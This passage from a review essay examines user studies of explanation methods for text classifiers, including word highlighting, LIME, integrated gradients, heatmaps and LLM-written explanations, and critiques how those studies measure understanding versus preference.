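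The lists may have helped because they suggest words to add, while highlighting can only mark words already in the text. Adding a word may be an easier way to make a fake review look genuine than removing one. About 18% of the insertions in the test reviews contained a word from the lists. A linear copy also gives each word the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next, whereas LIME and integrated gradients can score the same word differently in different reviews. The experiment had no group with lists but no highlighting, so it doesn't show whether the colours contributed anything.

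Participants apparently read LIME's highlighting well enough to follow it, but it led them to less useful words. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received 67% of their first substitutions, the highest share for any method, compared with about 20% of edits if they had chosen words at random. But edits to these words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear copy.

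The intervals in the table may be too narrow because the published regression adjusts for which set of test reviews a participant saw, but not for how good each participant was at rewording sentences. This matters most for the borderline results and is unlikely to overturn the result for the word lists.

Later research has mostly tested related questions instead of repeating the editing task. The closest follow-up is probably Schuff's 2024 experiment with a simple dictionary-based classifier. Neither highlighting nor bar charts significantly improved people's predictions in that experiment. Newer studies of tables and written explanations have found clearer benefits.

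### Guessing a label from the top words

In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed crowd workers only the words with the highest importance scores and asked them to guess the text's label. A worker might see "poor" and nine other words from a film review, with a dot in place of each hidden word, and answer "negative", "positive" or "I don't know".

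The study had 800 workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Half of them judged texts that BERT had classified correctly, and the other half judged texts it had misclassified. Each half worked with 100 film reviews and 100 news articles, with each article in one of four categories such as sports or business. The researchers used seven scoring methods to choose the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words, and also chose words at random for comparison. Five workers judged each selection, which counted as a success if the true label received more votes than any other answer.

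A method's overall score is a weighted average of its success rates $p_k$ for the five numbers of words:

$$s = \sum_k w_k\,p_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\bar p}{5\,\bar p_k}$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average success rate of all the methods, including random selection, with *k* words, and $\bar p$ is the average of $\bar p_k$ over every *k*. Values of *k* with lower average success rates get more weight. For film reviews, the weight falls from 0.23 for 5 words to 0.18 for 40.

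The table shows the results for correctly classified texts. Attention weights are numbers inside BERT that control how much it draws on each word when processing the others. Like integrated gradients, input × gradient and DeepLIFT are attempts to improve on plain gradients.

| Method | Film reviews, 5 words | Film reviews, 40 words | Film reviews, overall | News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 87 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
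| Plain gradients | 75 | 85 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 84 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 78 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Input × gradient | 46 | 52 | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 25 | 54 | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Integrated gradients did best on both kinds of text, and five words it selected were often enough to identify the label. LIME did no better than random selection. However, the researchers used the default settings for every method, and LIME's scores depend on how many altered copies of a text it creates, so it might do better with a more careful setup.

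A low percentage can reflect caution as well as wrong guesses, because ties and "I don't know" votes can prevent a success. This is why random words score below 50% on film reviews, even though there are only two labels. The voting also makes people look more accurate than they are individually. If there were only two possible answers and five workers each independently had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right 84% of the time.

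Success in this task shows that the words are informative to people, not that the model relied on them. For the toy classifier, a faithful method would put "Maria" first, and a worker who saw only that name would have no basis for guessing the label. An unfaithful method that put "delicious" first would score much better. The task therefore penalises faithful explanations of models that rely on unexpected words, even though those models most need explaining.

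LIME was the worst method in the human task at finding words that helped people, although it had done better than integrated gradients in an automatic test of which words mattered to the model. Lu and colleagues cite these earlier results for BERT on film reviews, in which deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.32, compared with 0.17 for integrated gradients.

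The true label and the model's answer differ on the misclassified texts, so these texts could help separate guessing the label from predicting the model. Workers shown the top five words from integrated gradients chose the true label for 21 of the 100 film reviews, about as often as those shown random words (19). Lu and colleagues take the generally low success rates as a sign that the scores reveal why the model went wrong. They may be right, but they counted only guesses of the true label. For a film review, every wrong guess matches the model's answer and would count as a success in forward simulation, but the published counts combine these guesses with ties and "I don't know" answers. The researchers have released the individual answers, so anyone could score them against the model's label without recruiting new participants.

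The results for news articles are more puzzling. Shown five words picked by integrated gradients, workers chose the true category for half of the articles that BERT had misclassified, compared with 15% when the words were random. The words meant to explain BERT's wrong answers often led people to the right ones, so a developer trying to find out why BERT had made a mistake might learn little from them.

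Showing more words sometimes seemed to make people less accurate. For 28 of the 100 correctly classified film reviews, workers recognised the label from a few of the words chosen by integrated gradients but not from a larger selection. Lu and colleagues suggest that single words can mislead readers, as single pixels in an image rarely do. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because different workers judged each selection. If workers had an independent 80% chance of success with each of the five selections, we would expect reversals in 56 of 100 reviews even if no word were misleading.

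### Explanations that point to the wrong place

Randomly chosen words are obviously poor explanations, but real explanation methods are more likely to be partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can predict a model when its explanations have different amounts of error. They used time series (measurements plotted as a line over time), so the results apply to highlighted text only by analogy.

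Each line had 200 points. A stretch of 30 points contained either a peak, which the simulated AI labelled class A, or a valley, which it labelled class B. Random ups and downs of similar size made this stretch hard to find without help. A heatmap marked the stretch as important, covering 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it depending on the participant's group. The rest of the colour fell on a neighbouring part of the line. The 200 participants predicted the class of 20 lines with feedback and then 20 more without it, with the heatmap on screen throughout. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

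| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Reducing correctness from 100% to 70% lowered accuracy by 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). The effect of reducing it only to 85% was unclear, as the results were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference.

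Baer and colleagues think this pattern points to a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping. But random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so once accuracy had fallen to 54.4%, it could drop only a few more points. A steady decline that levelled off near 50% would look much the same.

Even perfectly correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of the test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them.

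All four groups saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show that a partly wrong explanation is worse than none. Baer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clearly wrong explanations made people perform worse. But people in those studies did a task with an AI's help, so they might have done worse because they trusted the AI too much or too little, rather than because they misunderstood it.

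The percentages probably don't carry over to text. Moving a heatmap sideways can cut a peak in half, and half a peak next to random noise may be unrecognizable. In text, if three of ten highlighted words are wrong, people can still understand the other seven. They may also dismiss an implausible wrong word, such as "the", but accept a plausible one.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on text with a classifier whose word weights they know exactly. They could show one group the true scores and show other groups scores that have been swapped between words. Swapping the scores of "Maria" and "delicious" would produce a plausible error, and swapping those of "delicious" and "brought" would produce an implausible one. Including a group that sees no highlighting would show whether people do worse with either error than with no explanation.

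### Why tables may teach people more than texts

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) included a group without explanations in a forward simulation experiment with 335 online participants. The models classified cases described by five facts, such as the alcohol content and acidity of a wine. Participants studied 20 cases with feedback, then made 72 test predictions of the model's output. One group saw bars showing how strongly each fact counted for or against the predicted class. Another saw bars only for the facts that supported it. Both of these groups made half of their test predictions without the bars.

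People who had studied the cases with either kind of bar later predicted the model's output better than the control group, even without the bars, although the statistical significance of the differences varied between the three datasets. Arora and colleagues looked for this kind of lasting benefit from highlighted text and mostly did not find it. Predictions made with the bars on the screen are less informative, because someone who sees the full set can often add them up to get the answer.

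The difference between tables and texts may be due to repetition. Every wine is described by the same five facts, such as its alcohol content, so people learn more about those facts with each case. Each hotel review contains many words that weren't in earlier ones. Hase and Bansal also found that LIME helped with tables but not with film reviews. But the two newer experiments differ in other ways too. Participants in the hotel experiment could try out their own edits, which may have made their control groups harder to beat. The researchers in the wine experiment excluded 165 people who failed a test of whether they understood the interface, which probably made the bars look more helpful than they would be for everyone.

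The wine experiment also suggests that it matters whether an explanation shows evidence against a class as well as for it. When people saw only the supporting bars, their answers in 22% to 35% of the sessions best fitted a strategy that ignored the bars. Some people looked for patterns in the lengths of the bars without considering the facts behind them. With bars in both directions, people consistently weighed the evidence for and against each class. Adding a second colour to white-to-red highlighting, for words that count against the label, might help people learn more, but this would need to be tested with text.

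### Written explanations and simulated participants

Much of the recent work on predicting text models uses other kinds of explanation or replaces the human participants with language models. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a model's output for beer reviews and news articles, first without an explanation and then with one that showed how much broader concepts had contributed. The explanation was for the same text, so it could give the answer away. The researchers also chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so a participant could have scored that well by labelling every text correctly. Hase and Bansal had tried to avoid both problems five years earlier.

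Written explanations seem more promising than highlighting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version. They predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer. A written explanation can include a fact or rule that also applies to the changed question, while highlighting only marks words in the original. People may also prefer written explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, most participants judged word highlighting negatively, though this does not show how much they learned from it.

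A second study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared single words with whole sentences as explanations. GPT-5-mini, a language model, stood in for human participants, predicting how three other models would answer questions about a passage. Telling it which word had mattered most for an earlier answer changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Telling it which sentence had mattered most raised its accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 points. This fits the idea that isolated words give too little information to predict what a model will do next. But GPT-5-mini may reason differently from a person, and it received the explanations as text, so the experiment did not test how people read colours.

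In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with simulated participants. They asked language models to predict text classifiers' outputs, with or without explanations such as LIME scores. Three of the four language models improved slightly with explanations. But the language models were right more than 70% of the time on several datasets even when they received only a task description and the label names.

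The researchers balanced the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A score of 70% therefore requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The language models apparently often made the same mistakes as the classifier when they labeled the texts on their own. People may do this too, for example when they and the classifier both mislabel a sarcastic review. So besides balanced texts, a test of highlighting needs participants who see the same texts without highlights.

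## What people say they prefer

Tests with a right answer take a lot of work to design, so many researchers ask people which explanation they find clearer or more helpful. These preferences matter because users can ignore a display they dislike. In two recent studies of text classifiers, medical experts preferred background colour to bars, and online participants preferred written sentences to background colour. Neither study shows whether the preferred format helped people understand the classifier better.

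### Five medical experts and four displays

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested displays for a classifier that sorts medical research articles by type of study. They built it into Epistemonikos, a website that doctors use to find medical evidence. Five medical experts from different specialties each classified 200 abstracts. They saw the category the classifier had predicted and its probability, along with the abstract in one of four forms:

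- plain text
- a background colour that got darker as a word's score rose
- letters that got darker as the score rose
- a horizontal bar under each word

The scores were attention weights from the last layer of the network, and researchers disagree about whether such weights faithfully reflect what a network relies on. After each abstract, the expert rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the marked words had been. The table gives the average ratings for the marked words. A dash means the researchers give no number.

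| Type of article | Background colour | Text darkness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

All of these averages are below the middle of the scale, while the probability scored above 4. This is understandable because the classifier had scored about 97% on test articles. Experts have little need for marked words when predictions are nearly always right, even if the words accurately show what the classifier relied on.

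The low ratings for bars surprised the researchers, since people usually judge lengths more accurately than colours. But the experts were rating how much the bars helped them classify, which didn't require comparing two words' scores. A 250-word abstract also needs 250 bars, which crowd the page. The bars that removed the word length effect for Schuff and colleagues were separate from the text and used with short reviews. If a bar sits under a word and can be at most as wide as that word, longer words get longer bars for the same score, so the bars no longer remove the effect.

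The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Lower scores are better except on the performance scale, where the researchers treat higher scores as better.

| Scale | Plain text | Background colour | Text darkness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Physical demand | 25.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Time pressure | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
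| Performance | 61.6 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

The experts found background colour the least demanding and plain text the least frustrating, perhaps because they already knew the website without any markings. They found bars the most frustrating, but thought they had performed slightly better with bars than with background colour. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how often the experts chose the right category with each display, so we can't tell whether they were right about this.

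### A thousand ratings from five people

Only five experts gave the 1,000 ratings of the explanations, one for each abstract. The researchers analysed the ratings with a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether they depend on the display, the type of article or a combination of the two. The researchers don't mention adjusting for which expert gave each rating.

This can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose the abstracts were spread evenly over the four displays and five categories, giving 50 for each combination. If all the ratings were independent, the difference of 0.83 between background colour and bars for systematic reviews would have a standard error of about 0.22 and a p-value below 0.001.

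Now suppose that the experts differ in how much they prefer background colour, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. This number is invented, but it is plausible on a five-point scale. The standard error of their average preference is then at least:

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.36$$

With five experts, this gives a p-value of about 0.08. More abstracts per expert would not help. One expert who rated background colour three points above bars would add 0.6 to the average difference. Even if all five experts preferred background colour, the result could be chance, since five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

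The workload scores have the same problem. Their standard deviations range from 11 to 31 points, and each average in the table comes from five answers if each expert filled in the questionnaire once per display. The results are a reasonable guide to what these five experts liked, but weak evidence of what doctors in general would like.

The paper doesn't report each expert's averages separately, so readers can't see whether all five agreed. In a second phase, the experts chose their own display or turned the markings off. Those choices would be the most direct evidence of preference, but the paper doesn't report them either.

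### Written sentences against highlighting

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, has a much larger sample. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, simple reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long ones that kept urging them to buy. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which decided whether a review was fake and explained why in everyday language.

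They then compared its explanations with highlighting from a separate fake-review classifier. That highlighting used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to individual words.

Each participant saw the same six reviews, with both explanations for each, and had to spend at least two minutes on every review. For each review, they answered 13 questions on a scale from "much better" for the sentences to "much better" for the highlighting. Every round included an attention check. Of the 192 people recruited online, 26 failed at least one check, which left 166.

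The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference and positive numbers favour the sentences.

| Scale | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The analysis treats 166 people's answers about six reviews as 996 independent observations, which repeats the mistake of ignoring who gave each rating. The mistake hardly matters here, because even if each person's six answers counted as only one, the standard error for satisfaction would be 1.04/√166, or about 0.08, and the average would still be more than 16 standard errors above zero. These participants clearly preferred the sentences. A bigger limitation is that everyone judged the same six reviews,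 so the preference might be weaker for other reviews.

The six scales also overlap too much to count as six separate pieces of evidence, with only mental effort fairly distinct. The correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, and 0.96 between trust and help with the decision. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating.

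Participants complained that the highlighting looked arbitrary and did not explain why the marked words mattered. One wrote, "I found the word highlighting quite difficult to follow", and another asked for a short note next to the highlights explaining their relevance. A few liked that the highlighting was quick to read. Some found the sentences too long or repetitive, and some suggested combining short sentences with a few highlights.

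The comparison put highlighting at a disadvantage. The published examples show the highlighted reviews in lower case with almost no punctuation, and some words are split across lines. Participants also had to spend two minutes on each review, which removed the advantage of highlighting being quick to read. The researchers point out that fake reviews are a difficult case for highlighting because real and fake ones use much the same words.

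### Good reasons that may not be the model's reasons

In one of the six reviews, the writer praises a pair of gym gloves and claims to have used them for a couple of months, then complains of not having used them yet. ChatGPT's explanation pointed out this contradiction, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the review. Highlighting the words "months" and "used" would not make it clear.

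But a good reason to distrust a review may not be the reason a classifier rejected it. The researchers based the sentences on how people judge reviews and did not test whether the sentences were faithful to any model. The highlights came from a different classifier, so the study can't show which format better explains a given model. Participants may have found the highlights arbitrary because the format is poor, because the scores were unfaithful, or because that classifier relies on odd words.

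The instructions to ChatGPT also asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and participants then rated how convincing and trustworthy it was. High ratings show that ChatGPT followed its instructions, but convincing explanations can be wrong. Another of the six reviews, of an e-book, was rambling and repetitive. ChatGPT correctly called it fake, but partly because the review didn't mention a Kindle's screen or battery life, which an e-book review has no reason to discuss. The researchers don't report ratings for individual reviews, so we don't know whether participants noticed this mistake.

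Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive explanation can mislead, and argue that an explanation should account for both the model's decision and the evidence in the review. Their participants' ratings don't directly measure whether an explanation does either. Participants found the sentences clear but had no way to check them against the model.

### Putting the same scores into words

An earlier study, *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022), made a fairer comparison by presenting the same scores as colours and as words. It used integrated gradients to explain how BERT classified 80 film reviews and 120 news articles. One format highlighted words in red if they counted towards the predicted label and in blue if they counted against it. In another, a program inserted the most important words into ready-made sentences. For a third, the researchers gave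 GPT-3.5 the text, every word's score and BERT's label, and asked it to explain the prediction briefly.

Ten people guessed BERT's label from the text and one explanation, then rated the explanation from 1 to 7. They had little or no experience with explanation methods, but they weren't typical lay participants because they all had a background in computational linguistics.

| Format | Films: correct guesses | Films: helpful | Films: easy to understand | News: correct guesses | News: helpful | News: easy to understand |
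|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| Ready-made sentences | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

People liked the GPT-3.5 descriptions best for both kinds of text. For news articles, however, they guessed BERT's label correctly slightly less often with the descriptions than with highlighting. The gap of about two points could easily be chance, but it was nearly six points for the articles BERT had misclassified (64.5% against 70.2%).

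The descriptions led to the most correct guesses for film reviews, but the scores may not be the reason. GPT-3.5 had access to BERT's label when it wrote the descriptions. The researchers removed the label and close synonyms, but hints such as "positive emotions" could remain, and with only two possible labels, a hint is enough to guess the right one.

The descriptions sometimes misrepresented the scores. By the researchers' count, GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly in all of its descriptions of news articles but in only 72.5% of its descriptions of film reviews, where it often treated a negative score as negative sentiment. It once changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It also tended to leave out high-scoring words that seem unimportant, such as function words.

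Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model to predict BERT's label from the descriptions alone. For news articles, it was right 92% of the time with the ready-made sentences and 69% with the GPT-3.5 descriptions. The ready-made sentences, which people liked less, therefore seem to have contained more information about BERT.

Newer language models would probably copy numbers more reliably than GPT-3.5, but turning explanations into fluent prose may still lose useful information. Hong and Roth had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the results of an explanation method as one fluent sentence. GPT-5-mini, standing in for human participants, predicted other models' answers only 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points more accurately with these rewrites than with no explanation. Quoting the most important sentence of the passage helped it much more.

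### Feeling informed and being informed

When participants in the news experiment guessed BERT's label wrongly, they still gave the GPT-3.5 descriptions an average of 5.10 out of 7 for being easy to understand, compared with 4.08 for highlighting. This is the experiment's most worrying result. The descriptions may well have been easy to understand, but that gave participants little warning that they had misjudged the model.

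Baer and colleagues found a similar gap with heatmaps over time series. When heatmaps were only 55% correct, participants' predictions were barely better than guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Across all groups, five ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with the accuracy of people's predictions (at most 0.24). The correlation with accuracy was somewhat stronger when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), so ratings were less informative about understanding when the explanations were faulty.

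Two studies outside text classification compared useful explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learning about Social Security decisions said they were satisfied with placebic explanations, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations improved people's scores, but survey ratings did not differ significantly.

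People can also prefer the format they perform better with. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) reports that users with moderate or high expertise found text more usable than a SHAP chart. It also cites earlier work in which lay users performed better with text than with visual explanations. A popular format is therefore not necessarily misleading, but its popularity is weak evidence that people understand the model.

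### How to tell a disliked format from a misleading one

How much people like an explanation can differ from how accurately they understand the classifier. For the classifier that relies on the waiter's name, "Maria", a bar chart gives that name the tallest bar. A viewer may find the chart ugly and the reason absurd, rate it 2 out of 7, and still correctly report that the name mattered most. Another viewer may give a 7 to the sentence "The review is positive because the customer enjoyed the delicious soup" and come away with a false belief about the classifier. A faithful explanation of a strange model will often be unpopular because it shows the model's strange reasons.

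To separate these cases, researchers could use a classifier with known word weights and show the same scores as highlighting, bars or ready-made sentences. They would need to ask several kinds of question:

- While the explanation is visible, which of two words does it mark as more important? The scores provide the right answer, so this tests reading.
- After it has disappeared, how will the classifier label some new reviews, including ones it gets wrong? This again needs a comparison group without explanations.
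- How sure are they of each answer? Someone who is wrong and confident has been misled, while someone who is wrong and unsure may only be confused.
- How much do they like the explanation?

Swapping the scores of "Maria" and "delicious" for some participants would also be useful in studies of preference. People may well prefer the false version, since "delicious" is a more sensible reason. If they do, they are giving higher ratings to explanations that match their expectations, and a company that chose explanations by user ratings would tend to hide the classifier's reliance on odd words such as "Maria".

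If people read bars more accurately than colours but disliked them, a designer could try to make the bars less crowded without changing what they show. Better wording alone would probably not help if people loved the sentence explanations but predicted the classifier's output no better than the group without explanations. Researchers could then let participants switch the explanation off, as Carvallo and colleagues did in their second phase, because even an accurate display helps little if people choose not to look at it.
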